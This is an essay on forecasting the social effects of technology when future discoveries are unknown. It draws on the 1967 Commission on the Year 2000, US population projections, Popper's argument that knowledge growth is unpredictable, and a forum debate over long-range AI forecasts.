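# Forecasting the social effects of technology when future discoveries are unknown

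## What a social forecast has to assume about future knowledge

A social forecast describes what a society will be like at some later date, including how many people will live in it, what work they will do, how they will govern themselves, and what weapons their government will hold. What a society is like depends partly on what its people know how to do, and nobody can list today what people will first learn in ten or twenty years. Better statistics do not remove this difficulty. A forecaster in 1937 could have read every figure correctly and still had no evidence from which to predict the nuclear weapons on which the great powers rested their defense in 1960, because physicists did not discover fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, until the end of 1938.

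Some decisions take so long to produce results that the people making them have to assume something about the years between. The sociologist Daniel Bell put the cycle for rebuilding American cities at thirty-five years and the training of a doctor at fourteen. He gave these figures in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a volume of papers and transcripts from the Commission on the Year 2000, which he chaired for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Donald Schon, a commission member who studied technological change, argued in the same volume that anyone who decides not to forecast is still assuming that the relevant present conditions will last.

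### Discovery, spread and effects

Clients ask forecasters for three things, one of which is the next discovery. Eugene Rostow, a lawyer on the Commission, credited a Professor Hoyle with the remark that if someone had gathered the wisest people in medicine in 1890 and asked them for the most important medical discovery of the next fifteen years, none would have named the X-ray. This is a thought experiment, not a record of actual forecasts, but a physicist did discover X-rays in 1895.

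Other clients want to know how fast and how far an existing technology will spread. Schon observed in Daedalus that technological forecasters usually take the invention as given and estimate its adoption. He thought a five-year forecast for synthetic fibers would probably be within 15 percent of the true figure. He thought a ten-year forecast for numerically controlled production equipment (machines that follow coded instructions) was much less likely to be that close.

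A technology's effects on society can change while the technology stays the same. The economist Martin Shubik gave the Commission an example with cars. Analysts could already work out what the roads would look like with 120 million cars. But if the government taxed private cars heavily and rented cars lightly, and rental firms could bring a car to anyone's door in five minutes, people would use the same cars very differently.

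Only the request for the next discovery mentions new knowledge, but the other two requests also depend on it. Schon pointed out that a forecast of one technology's spread implies a forecast of the new technologies that will compete with it. Ithiel Pool, a political scientist, found the same dependence in a set of expert predictions from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND's scientists and non-scientists had made incompatible assumptions about future knowledge. The non-scientists mostly predicted a little more of whatever was already happening. The scientists predicted, among other things, genetic control, and Pool thought a change of that size would put the simple extrapolations in every other field in doubt.

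### Forecast, conditional projection, baseline

Population is a good subject on which to learn the vocabulary, because the arithmetic is simple and the assumptions are easy to see. Warren Thompson and P. K. Whelpton, of the Scripps Foundation for Research in Population Problems, prepared population estimates for the United States government that appeared in 1934, 1937 and 1943. Whelpton, the statistician of the pair according to *Reminiscences*, worked by the component method, which the Census Bureau later took over with his advice. The method divides the population by age and sex and carries each group forward in steps:

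*population after five years = population now + births − deaths + net immigration*

Births depend on the number of women at each age and the fertility rate at that age, and deaths depend on the mortality rate at each age. Given these rates, a forecaster can calculate the rest with simple arithmetic.

The rates themselves come from judgment. In *Estimates of future population of the United States, 1940-2000*, Thompson and Whelpton (1943) looked at past rates in various countries and states, estimated the highest and lowest rates probable in the year 2000, set a medium rate about halfway between, and filled in the years back to 1940. Clyde Kiser, reviewing the work in *Estimates of Future Population of the United States*, counted twelve resulting series. Nine combined each of three fertility paths with each of three mortality paths, and the other three added 100,000 net immigrants a year to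 three of those combinations.

In the medium series with immigration, the population peaks at 167.1 million in 1995. That one number can serve as three kinds of statement:

- A **conditional projection** states what follows if stated assumptions hold, without a claim that they will hold. "If fertility and mortality follow the medium paths and 100,000 people a year arrive, the population will peak at 167.1 million in 1995" is a conditional projection. It is correct if the arithmetic is correct.
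- A **forecast** is a claim about what will happen. "The population will peak at about 167 million in 1995" is a forecast, and its author has to believe that the assumptions will hold, or at least that the errors will cancel.
- A **baseline** is a reference future from which a forecaster measures departures. The 1990 census counted about 249 million people, more than 80 million above this series, and a demographer can ask how much of the gap came from births, how much from longer lives and how much from immigration.

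Bell described the Commission's hypothetical futures as a "prospective experiment". If the year 2000 turned out differently, people living then could compare it with the hypothesis and look for what had intervened. A baseline can be useful for this comparison even if it is unlikely to come true.

### The projection that Revelle remembered

The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave the 1965 sessions an example of readers losing track of these distinctions. In the version Daedalus printed, a government planning body had predicted in 1935 that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990, but the country already had 190 million by 1965. The man responsible had warned that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. Revelle said everybody accepted the number and ignored the warning.

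Revelle was speaking from memory, and some of his details need correcting. The 1937 and 1943 figures below come from Kiser, and the 1938 figure comes from a newspaper report, *Decrease After 1980*.

| Published | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Medium fertility and mortality, no immigration | 153.0 million in 1980 |
| 1938 | No rise in births, no change in immigration policy | Peak of 158 million in 1980 |
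| 1943 | Medium fertility and mortality, no immigration | Peak of 161.4 million in 1985 |
| 1943 | Medium fertility and mortality, 100,000 immigrants a year | Peak of 167.1 million in 1995 |
| 1943 | Low fertility, high mortality, no immigration | 129.1 million in 2000 |
| 1943 | High fertility, low mortality, no immigration | 198.7 million in 2000 |

No set of population projections came out in 1935. Revelle's 165 million is closest to the 1943 medium series with immigration, so he may have had the figure roughly right and the date wrong by eight years. He may also have been thinking of the 1934 set. His 190 million for 1965 is sound. In his 1960 paper *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, Joseph Davis recorded a gain of 28 million people, about 18.5 percent, over the 1950s, which implies a population of roughly 179 million in 1960. He expected the 1960s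 to add at least as many people.

The complaint about readers is less well supported. In July 1938 the newspaper article *Population Trends* explained that the figure of 158 million meant only that one could draw such a curve "if present trends in births and deaths continue", and added that forty years was long enough for all sorts of things to happen. *Decrease After 1980* also kept the condition. These two newspaper items don't show what planners did with the number, but they do show that "everybody" is too strong.

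A forecaster who offers a high, a medium and a low series has varied the assumptions only as far as present conditions suggest, so the range may be much too narrow. According to Kiser, the lowest and highest of the 1943 projections of the US population marked the extreme limits of what seemed possible under conditions at the time. By 1965, on Revelle's figure, the population was already within nine million of the highest projection for 2000. Americans had begun to marry younger and in greater numbers, and births had soared; Davis called the result "wholly unexpected". The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Census Bureau's projections of August 1950, its first to take account of the upsurge. Births over the ten fiscal years 1950 to 1959 exceeded even the high projection by 2.1 million, or 5 percent.

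Revelle's forecast at the same 1965 sessions shows that extrapolation itself was not the problem. He extended the trend in carbon dioxide and told the Commission that the air in 2000 would contain about 25 percent more of it than the air in 1900. The forecast was nearly right because people kept burning more fuel, as it assumed. He was far less sure how much the climate would warm, and gave a range from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees.

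### The two assumptions

The population projections failed because they misjudged people's behavior; no discovery caused the baby boom. Forecasts also rest on assumptions about future knowledge and destruction, which are harder to see because authors often leave them unstated.

**Continuity of knowledge** is the assumption that no discovery within the forecast period will overturn the relations on which the forecast rests. It still allows for many discoveries. Thompson and Whelpton listed new drug treatments and advances in nutrition science among their reasons for revising the 1937 estimates so soon. These changed the mortality rates used in the method but not the method itself. Bell speculated in 1967 that the control of aging might be at hand. Such control would have broken the link between a person's age and the risk of death, on which every population table depends.

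A long run of success is weak evidence that a relation will last. Davis described a logistic curve for population, published by Pearl and Reed in 1920, that rises steeply and then levels off toward a ceiling. It stayed fairly close to the census counts from 1920 to 1950. But the 1960 count was going to be far above it, and Davis judged that the curve's most basic assumption had become untenable. The cause here too was behavior, but a forecaster who relies on continuity of knowledge faces the same risk that a relation will fail after thirty years of agreement.

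The other assumption concerns what people do with capabilities they already have. A **worst-case capability** is the most destructive thing a technology makes possible. The **non-use assumption** is that this capability will exist but nobody will use it within the forecast period. Davis stated a condition of this sort explicitly when he predicted vigorous population growth in the 1960s "if only we escape catastrophic destruction" of people and resources and severe damage to fertility. Thompson and Whelpton had treated ordinary war similarly in 1943. Their main series left out future war losses, and a separate set of tables gave the deductions to make for assumed losses.

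The two assumptions can fail separately. A forecaster in 1937 lacked the knowledge that led to nuclear weapons, so any forecast of military affairs in 1960 was bound to fail because it assumed continuity of knowledge. Davis knew about the weapons in 1960, but his forecast depended on nobody using them. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute built their surprise-free projection for the Commission by continuing present trends, and they listed a growing capability for mass destruction among those trends. Anyone who extends that trend still has to decide whether to assume that the capability will go unused.

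A forecaster can choose among three baseline assumptions about how knowledge will continue. A **fixed-knowledge baseline** includes only existing inventions. A **known-science baseline** allows any invention consistent with present science, but no new science. With a **steady-rate baseline**, the forecaster assumes that discoveries will continue at the past rate, but doesn't specify what they will be.

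### Belief or device

A forecaster may believe either assumption, that no discovery of that kind will come before 2000 or that no government will use its nuclear weapons. The forecaster may also adopt it only to make a question answerable. Shubik gave Daedalus readers a clear example of this second use when he said that if one assumes doctors can cure cancer, one can predict what will happen to the health of the population. He assumed a cure in order to study its effects, without claiming that one existed.

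Beliefs and devices call for different criticism. Someone who states a belief ought to say how probable it is and give evidence for it, such as how often comparable discoveries have come in the past or what has so far kept governments from using their weapons. If the event happens, it counts against the belief. The possibility that a device will turn out false is no objection to it, since its author never claimed it was true. The useful questions are whether the author stated it openly, how much the answer would change without it, and whether it excludes what the client wanted to know about.

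Davis's condition passes that last test for some purposes and fails it for others. A school board in 1960 needed to know how many teenagers to expect, and a projection that set nuclear war aside served it well. If war had destroyed the country, wasted classrooms would have been among the smaller losses. But a civil defense planner could not use the same projection to judge how safe Americans would be in 1970, because it excluded the main danger. Nor could the planner cite it as evidence that nuclear war was unlikely, because it had only assumed that no such war would happen.

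In practice, authors drift between projection and prediction. Thompson and Whelpton disclaimed prediction, yet Kiser noticed that they gave "an implicit blessing" to their medium series. Davis printed some of his projections with a note that he endorsed none of them, but elsewhere in the same paper he identified the official series he found more credible. Fred Iklé, who worked on the methods of prediction, worried that the Commission would also drift toward prediction if it concentrated on a single baseline. Parts of the RAND picture of 2000 already looked a little foolish to him in 1965; it placed missile defense at the end of the century, but he thought it belonged in 1967. In his summary of the sessions, Bell partly addressed this worry by committing the Commission to several hypothetical futures, reasoning that considering only one could close off others that people might prefer.

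Schon argued in Daedalus that planners should treat forecasts as tools and notice how much each policy depends on them. Unemployment insurance works whether many people claim it or few, so a government can adopt it with only a vague idea of the future. A job-training program depends on predicting which skills employers will want. Schon considered it a weakness in a policy if it needed an accurate, specific, long-range forecast to succeed.

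## Deciding what cannot be forecast: the argument that new knowledge is unpredictable

If forecasters could predict discoveries, they could include them in their forecasts and would not have to assume continuity of knowledge. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting discoveries is logically impossible, so more data would not help.

### Popper's five statements

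By "historicism" Popper meant an approach to the social sciences that makes historical prediction their main aim and expects to achieve it by finding the laws, trends or rhythms behind history. Marxism was an example he knew from the inside, since he had for a time accepted its claim that socialism was bound to come. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, Popper had developed his main objections by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In 1957 he claimed to have refuted it, in five statements:

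1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that would do for history what theoretical physics does for nature.
5. So historicists have misconceived their basic aim, and historicism collapses.

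Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to grant that knowledge influences history. His argument depended on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. He found this convincing even without a proof, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but he accepted that this remark did not prove the claim and said he had worked out a proof elsewhere.

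The step from unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history is weaker than it looks in the numbered list. Knowledge can strongly influence history without affecting every part of it. The number of sixteen-year-olds in a country ten years from now depends mostly on births that have already happened, so a demographer can forecast it without knowing what chemists will discover in the meantime. Popper himself limited his conclusion to historical developments so far as growing knowledge may influence them. He left room for economists and others to predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, which forecasters call conditional projections.

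Some of Popper's admirers have dropped this restriction. The journalist Samuel Brittan, in a comment that Popper's publisher prints with the book, credited it with ending futurology altogether. Brett Hall goes further and doubts that a social policy can have "expected results" at all. Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher who also follows Popper and has discussed his ideas with Hall, disagreed in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*. His example was the election of Javier Milei in Argentina. He was willing to wait four years and then compare the results of Milei's policies with what people had expected of them, which is how Popper wanted societies to learn. Masrani seems right, because nobody can make that comparison without having expected something. Hall's view would also rule out the social experiments that Popper recommended.

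### The proof about predictors

Popper's *The Open Universe*, published only in 1982, contains the proof that the preface had promised. Popper claimed that no predictor can predict its own future results by scientific methods. By "predictor" he meant a human scientist or a calculating machine that applies scientific laws to information about the present to derive what will happen. He credited the technique of the proof to a personal communication around 1950 from Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded the theory of computation.

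Days of the week make the reasoning easier to follow:

1. Suppose that a predictor will reach a certain result for the first time on Friday.
2. On Monday someone gives it a complete description of its own state, together with the correct laws, and sets it to work out what Friday's result will be.
3. Working this out takes time. If the predictor finishes on Friday or later, it has described the result after reaching it, and this is too late to count as a prediction.
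4. If it finishes on Wednesday, then it has the result on Wednesday. In that case Friday was not the first time it reached the result, which contradicts the supposition.
5. So a predictor never possesses, ahead of time, a result that it will reach only later.

The predictor in the Wednesday case got the answer early by making the discovery early. This can look like a verbal trick, but anyone who foresees a whole theorem, with its proof, has proved it, so nothing is left to discover on Friday.

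Another question is whether a machine could predict its own behavior in advance. A machine that simulates its own operation step by step takes at least one real step for each step it simulates, so the simulation can never overtake the machine. It would need a shortcut. Turing showed in 1936 that no shortcut works in every case, and a version of his proof is short. Suppose a program F can examine any other program and always determine correctly whether it will print "yes". Someone could then write a program C that runs F on C's own description, prints "no" if F predicts that C will print "yes", and prints "yes" if F predicts that it won't. F is wrong about C either way, so F cannot exist. Many programs are still easy to predict, because Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all of them.

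Popper extended the proof from one predictor to a society of them. If one laboratory works out on Monday what a second will discover on Friday, then somebody in the society already has the discovery on Monday. If we treat all the people and machines that exchange results as one large predictor, the five steps apply to it as they did to the single machine, so no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

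The proof requires four premises. First, predicting means deriving an answer from evidence, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Second, deriving the answer takes time. Third, the predictor belongs to the society whose knowledge it is trying to predict. Fourth, it must predict the full result. The proof doesn't depend on chance in nature, so it would hold even if the present fixed every later event. An observer outside the society could still foresee all our discoveries, as long as they never told us. Human forecasters are always insiders, so this exception doesn't help them. They can more easily settle for predicting less than the full result, and most replies to Popper rely on this.

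### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. While struggling to describe the rim, spokes and hub, the first person realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so its invention is no longer in the future. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists of working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to include that concept.

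Donald Schon had made nearly the same point to the Commission on the Year 2000 in 1967, when he said that predicting an invention is in effect making it.

MacIntyre's argument concerns describing a future discovery, whereas Popper's concerns knowing it. People can describe something long before they have any good reason to believe in it. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that a heavy nucleus struck by neutrons might break into several large fragments. Hardly anyone took up the suggestion, and chemists in Berlin didn't find evidence for it until more than four years later. A forecaster in 1937 could have read about fission in a German journal of applied chemistry, so it was no longer a radically new concept in MacIntyre's sense. But the forecaster would have had no reason to pick this suggestion out from all the other speculations in print, most of which came to nothing.

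MacIntyre's example of the wheel is a limited guide to other discoveries because it is an extreme case, in which even the words needed for the prediction are missing. For many discoveries, people have the words beforehand but lack the evidence, so they don't know which hypotheses are true. Prediction can still be just as hard in practice, but the difficulty varies, and a good judge of a field can sometimes do better than chance.

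Philosophers of science have also disputed whether Popper refuted anything. In 1978, Peter Urbach concluded in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. A 2004 article in *Synthese* reconstructed Popper's argument about new knowledge and defended it against some of its critics, but also contended that it rests on a weak form of historicism. One possible reason for that charge is that Popper's opening premise is a generalization about what drives history. Anyone who uses it to dismiss forecasts for the next century must also expect knowledge to keep growing and to keep mattering, which is itself a forecast from a trend. The charge makes little difference to forecasters. Their difficulty would go away if knowledge stopped growing, but hardly anyone would plan on that.

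### What remains predictable about discoveries

Popper's proof and MacIntyre's example both concern the content of discoveries, not their number or the rate at which they arrive. A patent office can estimate the number of applications it will receive next year closely enough to hire examiners, without knowing what the applications will contain. Herman Kahn advised forecasters to predict the rate of invention rather than the inventions themselves. The weakness of such a forecast is that it treats all discoveries alike. An estimate of how many physics papers would appear in 1939 could have been accurate to within a dozen without distinguishing the papers on fission from the rest.

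People also name some goals long before anyone can reach them. They talked about flying machines for centuries before 1903, and Shubik's cure for cancer is another example. In these cases the forecaster specifies what the invention will do but not how, so MacIntyre's objection doesn't apply. The Stone Age forecaster could have avoided the objection by predicting only that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years.

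But a forecast of that kind may leave out what a social forecaster most needs. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. He had the function roughly right, a weapon that draws on the energy inside atoms, but the mechanism wrong. His bombs go on exploding for years, and an airman drops them over the side by hand. Real nuclear weapons needed uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort could produce, and this strongly influenced which governments had them in 1960. Someone who took the function from Wells would still not have known who would own the weapons or how many there would be, because those facts depended on the physics, to which Popper's argument does apply.

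The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas gave evidence that discoveries are less arbitrary than the wheel example suggests. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) they listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus, Darwin and Wallace at natural selection, and Scheele and Priestley at oxygen. Ogburn and Thomas attributed the pattern to the state of the culture. Once the necessary parts of an invention exist and enough able people are working on the problem, it matters little who the individuals are, because someone is likely to put the parts together.

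If that is right, a well-informed person might sometimes see that a kind of discovery is near. But the list is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Ogburn and Thomas compiled it afterwards, when everyone knew which ideas had worked, and it contains no record of anyone having predicted them. Chance would also produce many duplicates. Suppose that a thousand researchers each choose at random one of a thousand problems that are ready to be solved, and that each solves the one chosen. On average, about 264 of the problems will have two or more solvers, and about 368 will have none. So a long list of duplicates is compatible with more than a third of the available discoveries going unmade in the period, and a forecaster could not tell from the list which ones. The duplicates do show that more than one person could reach these results from what was already known. That is evidence against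 the view that discoveries come from nowhere, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted when these would be made.

The reply that most limits Popper's proof is that a forecaster can give odds. A mathematician can say that a digit of pi no one has yet computed has a 10 percent chance of being a 7, and over many such digits, about a tenth will turn out to be 7s. This is a sensible forecast of a future result, made without working out the result early. Popper's five steps don't exclude it because they concern a predictor that derives the answer itself.

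In a discussion of Popper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said he could predict a 50 percent chance of knowing, in a minute's time, that a coin had landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that he will have some knowledge, not what that knowledge will be. The answer to Masrani was that we would expect to know how the coin had landed whatever we thought of the odds, so stating particular odds adds something to the prediction. That seems correct, because the odds give partial information about what we will learn.

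The coin and the digit each have a complete list of possible answers, two sides or ten digits, and the forecaster spreads the probability over them. A named goal, such as a commercial fusion power plant by 2030, also has a complete list, because the plant will either exist or not. Most people offered the same long odds on both sides of that bet would firmly prefer one side, so they evidently do hold graded beliefs about future technology. A radically new concept can't appear on such a list under its own name. A forecaster can at most reserve some probability for discoveries that nobody has named, and how much to reserve is a separate problem.

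### Masrani and Daniel on forecasts of AI

Popper aimed his argument at prophets of socialism, and Masrani turned it against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most heavily in what we do now. Many longtermists regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to that future, so the forum debate came to focus on whether Popper's argument also rules out long-range forecasts of AI. Masrani's main opponent was Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

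Daniel compared planning for AI to climate policy. He pointed out that between now and 2100, people will learn a great deal that bears on climate change, including how to build better batteries and perhaps how to take carbon out of the air. Popper held that such discoveries are unpredictable, yet hardly anyone concludes that governments should do nothing about the climate. If climate policy can rely on predictions of what will happen under certain conditions, Daniel saw no reason why planning for AI couldn't do the same. For example, we can say that if Moore's law continues (the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years), computing power equal to a human brain's will cost a certain amount by a certain year. He granted that the discussion of climate is better grounded, but he thought the difference was one of degree.

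Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, argued that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts because they rest on laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But a child who grows one foot in the first year and two feet in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty, because trends stop. Masrani took the distinction from Popper, who thought the central mistake of historicists was to treat a trend as a law and so become unable to imagine the conditions under which it would end.

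The distinction is sound, and forecasters can use it by writing down what would have to change for a trend to stop. But it separates climate from AI less cleanly than Masrani needs. Physical laws connect the carbon dioxide in the air to the temperature, but no law fixes how much fuel people will burn in 2070. Revelle's forecast of carbon dioxide for the year 2000 rested on a trend and held up well, and he was much less sure of the part of his forecast that rested on physics. Masrani also weakens his own contrast in an appendix, where he draws on the statistician Nate Silver to argue that the secure findings of climate science are modest, such as that more greenhouse gas means a warmer planet, and that detailed predictions eighty or a hundred years out are close to meaningless. He cites a 2008 survey in which only 19 percent of climate scientists thought that models did a good job of projecting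 sea levels fifty years ahead. If this is right, long-range forecasts of climate and AI have a good deal in common, which is all Daniel claimed.

Daniel's sentence about Moore's law starts with "if", so it is a conditional projection, although Masrani also treats it as mistaking a trend for a law. The real problem is the step from cheap hardware to human-level AI. Even if the trend holds and a brain's worth of computing becomes cheap, whether anyone can then build a machine that thinks as well as a person depends on what researchers will have learned about using the hardware. The projection covers the price of computing but doesn't cover that learning, which is the subject of Popper's argument. A forecaster who infers human-level AI from cheap hardware therefore needs a further assumption about future knowledge, and should state it.

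Daniel and Masrani drew opposite lessons from the same two books. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) projected a collapse of population and industry if growth continued. Daniel took them as a warning against planning only around the parts of the future that seem well defined. Masrani took them as examples of trends extended too far. For the famine prediction, at least, both can be right. *The Population Bomb* extended population growth but left out improvements in farming, which is close to a fixed-knowledge baseline, and presented the result as a prediction. *The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example for either side, because its conclusion assumed business as usual and the date Masrani quotes for the limits becoming evident, 2072, has not yet arrived.

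In the thread under his first post, Masrani also argued that the possible futures are infinite in number, because someone could shout any whole number tomorrow, and that expected values over them are therefore undefined. Daniel distinguished two claims. The first, that an infinite set of futures can't have probabilities, is false. If the number 1 has a probability of one half, the number 2 a quarter, the number 3 an eighth and so on, the probabilities add up to exactly 1. The second is that there is no principled way to choose among the many possible assignments of probabilities. Daniel replied that we normally choose using evidence about the matter in hand, and that a chief executive planning for long-run profit faces the same problem and gets by with simplified models. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the executive can check earlier guesses against results every quarter, which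 someone forecasting the next thousand years cannot do.

Masrani said that he was attacking only long-term predictions about the future of the human species, and that extending a trend a modest distance is fine. This is close to Popper's own restriction. But Masrani then gave, as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction, the claim that artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do) will exist within fifty years. Nothing in Popper supports calling that claim nonsensical. Like a claim about fusion power, it specifies a goal and a date and leaves the method open. It may be badly supported, but showing that requires examining the evidence for it.

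### What a forecaster may claim

Under Popper's argument, the forecaster of 1937 could still say a fair amount about military affairs in 1960. Conditional projections would be legitimate, for example that bombers would fly farther and carry more if weapons continued to work on known principles, or that a certain number of physicists would be at work by 1960 if universities went on training them at the same rate. The forecaster could also name the release of energy from the atomic nucleus as a goal, estimate the probability that someone would achieve it by 1960, and give reasons for the estimate. Most physicists would have advised a low probability, but with reasons given it would still have been a respectable forecast, and a general staff could have learned from it that there was something to watch.

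A forecaster could not have predicted how a nuclear weapon would work, what it would cost or who would be able to build one without doing the physics. Any forecast of world politics to 1960 would also have had to be conditional on no discovery of that importance being made.

The forecaster also had no right to say that no new principle would matter by 1960 because none was in sight. This inference is tempting when a forecast assumes continuity of knowledge without saying so, but Popper's argument doesn't support it. If nobody can describe tomorrow's discoveries today, we should expect to be unable to describe any whether or not a great one is coming, so our inability to do so is almost no evidence about the chance that one is.

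## Choosing what knowledge to hold constant

Because nobody can describe future discoveries, a forecaster has to make some assumption about them. Suppose that in 1955 an American electricity company wanted to know what power would cost in 2000. With a fixed-knowledge baseline, its forecaster would have considered only existing technologies (coal, gas and hydroelectric plants and the first small nuclear reactors) and estimated how many more plants companies would build. With a known-science baseline, the forecaster would also have considered fusion reactors, which nobody had built, and cheap solar power, since Bell Laboratories had demonstrated a silicon solar cell the year before. With a steady-rate baseline, the forecaster would have extended the decades-long fall in electricity prices without specifying which machines would cause it.

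The fixed-knowledge baseline would have worked best for forecasting 2000. Most American power still came from coal, gas, water and nuclear fission, while fusion supplied none and solar cells almost none. The long fall in power prices had stopped around 1970. The same baseline would have done worse for 2025, when solar panels were among the cheapest ways to add capacity. The choice of baseline therefore depends on the date being forecast as well as the subject.

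### Only inventions already made

In Daedalus, Daniel Bell came close to defending a fixed-knowledge baseline. He thought the more significant social changes come from existing goods and privileges spreading from a few people to many. The share of young Americans who went to college, for example, rose from 14 percent in 1939 to 42 percent by the mid-1960s. No invention caused this growth, but it changed what a university was. Bell expected the United States of 2000 to be more like that of 1967 than different from it, at least in its gadgets.

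The economist Wassily Leontief told the Commission on the Year 2000 that growth in quantities would force all kinds of adjustments even without any fundamental innovation. He suspected that people bring new technology into their forecasts partly because working through existing trends is boring. He also predicted that if everyone at the table projected a favorite trend, the trends would be incompatible. Even a single trend can be impossible to continue. By Bell's figures, the share of young people in college had tripled in about a generation, and it could not triple again, because that would put 126 percent of them in college. A forecaster can tell that this growth must slow without knowing anything about future inventions.

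A fixed-knowledge baseline suits short-term forecasts and forecasts of things that change slowly, such as housing. A new invention usually needs years to reach enough people to matter. The United States government's 1937 report on technological trends relied on this delay. Over longer periods, the baseline tends to overstate shortages, because it leaves out inventions that would relieve them, and to understate danger, because it leaves out new weapons and hazards.

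### Anything that present science allows

The Nobel Prize-winning physicist George Thomson, who had chaired the British wartime committee that judged a uranium bomb feasible, wrote *The Foreseeable Future* (1955) largely on a known-science baseline. He reasoned that technology depends on scientific principles, and that the principles people already understand give some basis for prediction, especially of what will not happen. For example, nobody will build an engine that puts out more energy than it takes in, however much money a government spends.

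This method can't anticipate inventions that depend on principles nobody has found. A physicist who applied it perfectly in 1937 would have left out the fission bomb. The method also gives very little indication of when an invention will arrive. Thomson applied for a patent on a fusion reactor in 1946, and fusion was consistent with the physics of the time, but seventy years later nobody was selling electricity from fusion.

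A known-science baseline can also include too much. Harold Orlans, who studied scientific institutions, warned the Commission against assuming that people will develop whatever is technically possible. He cited the Orion project, a plan to propel a spacecraft by exploding small atomic bombs behind it. When the government stopped funding the project, the physicist Freeman Dyson complained that nobody had ever before rejected a technology that was possible. Orlans also cited the nuclear-powered airplane, which engineers could have built but came too late to be useful. A forecaster using this baseline therefore needs separate evidence that somebody will want the invention and pay for it.

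The baseline is most useful for setting outer limits. An engineer designing a dam to last a century might ask what could replace it under present science, then check whether the dam would still be worth building if such a replacement appeared. The engineer need not expect that any will.

### Discoveries at the past rate

The political scientist Karl Deutsch gave the Commission a good example of reasoning from a steady rate. He imagined the same group meeting in 1765 to predict 1800, and again in 1865 to predict 1900. People had harnessed steam power in the first period and electricity in the second, so he expected major new energy sources between 1965 and 2000. He thought these would probably be nuclear, but could be as unexpected as electricity had been in 1865. But two periods are very few to reason from, and he chose energy as the category after seeing what both contained.

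Kahn advises forecasters to predict the rate of invention. Donald Schon's comments to the Commission show that Kahn related the rate of change to the input, meaning roughly the effort put into research. A forecaster could apply this by taking the record of the last ten years and adjusting it for funding. Suppose that laboratories produced forty useful drugs in the last decade and that their budget is about to double. They will produce eighty in the next decade if each drug costs the same to find as before, but only forty if the easy drugs have already been found and each new one costs twice as much. The forecast depends on how output responds to funding, which the ten-year record may not show if funding hardly changed during that time.

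Many forecasters track a measure of performance instead of counting inventions. Martin Shubik compared them to stock-market chartists, who extend the line on a graph, as opposed to fundamentalists, who study what a company does. Kahn thought people neglected charts because they looked too naive to be respectable. He said chartists had been extraordinarily successful in military technology. He said this was because fundamentalists have to leave out whatever nobody understands yet, even though it still affects the chart.

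Schon agreed that such forecasts could be quite accurate, but he raised two difficulties. Technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off, and forecasters find out where they were on the curve only afterwards. They also have to choose what to measure. If the thrust-to-weight ratio of aircraft engines stops following its curve, a forecaster can say that some other measure was the right one all along. Because forecasters can switch measures, they can make the method fit nearly any record, and its past successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Forecasters can reduce the problem by naming the measure in advance and keeping to it.

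A steady-rate baseline suits a client who needs to know a total or a level of performance but not its source. A finance ministry can use one to decide how large a reserve to keep for unforeseen needs, but not to decide which specialists to train, because that depends on what the discoveries are.

### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Anthony Wiener combined these approaches in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* and in an article for Daedalus. They thought that people who work with technology often exaggerate its social consequences, while people trained in the humanities rely too heavily on historical continuity. They wanted a method for separating what changes from what continues.

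They started with a "multifold trend" in thirteen parts, most of which they traced back hundreds of years:

- Culture was becoming more worldly, and elites more middle-class, bureaucratic and selected by merit.
- Scientific knowledge was accumulating, and societies were organizing research and innovation as permanent activities.
- The world was industrializing, people were becoming richer and more numerous, and fewer of them worked in farming, fishing and mining.
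- Cities, literacy and education were growing, and so was the capability for mass destruction.
- Change was speeding up, and all these trends were spreading around the world.

Kahn and Wiener grouped the events of the century into thirty-three-year periods and asked what a forecaster could have expected at the start of each. Someone in 1900 would have missed the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Depression and the new physics. Someone in 1933 would also have missed most of what followed. Kahn and Wiener noticed that relativity, quantum mechanics and Freud's account of the unconscious had overturned basic beliefs with remarkably little disruption, while the war had broken Europe's political structure. The size of a discovery's effect on science is evidently a poor guide to its effect on society.

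Kahn and Wiener then extended current trends to 2000. The result was a **surprise-free projection**, which continues present trends and seems less surprising than any other specific future. In such a projection, unlike a simple extrapolation, the forecaster adjusts the trends in light of theory and evidence. Simple extrapolation gave a world population of 7.2 billion, and Kahn and Wiener's adjusted figure was 6.4 billion. The actual population was about 6.1 billion.

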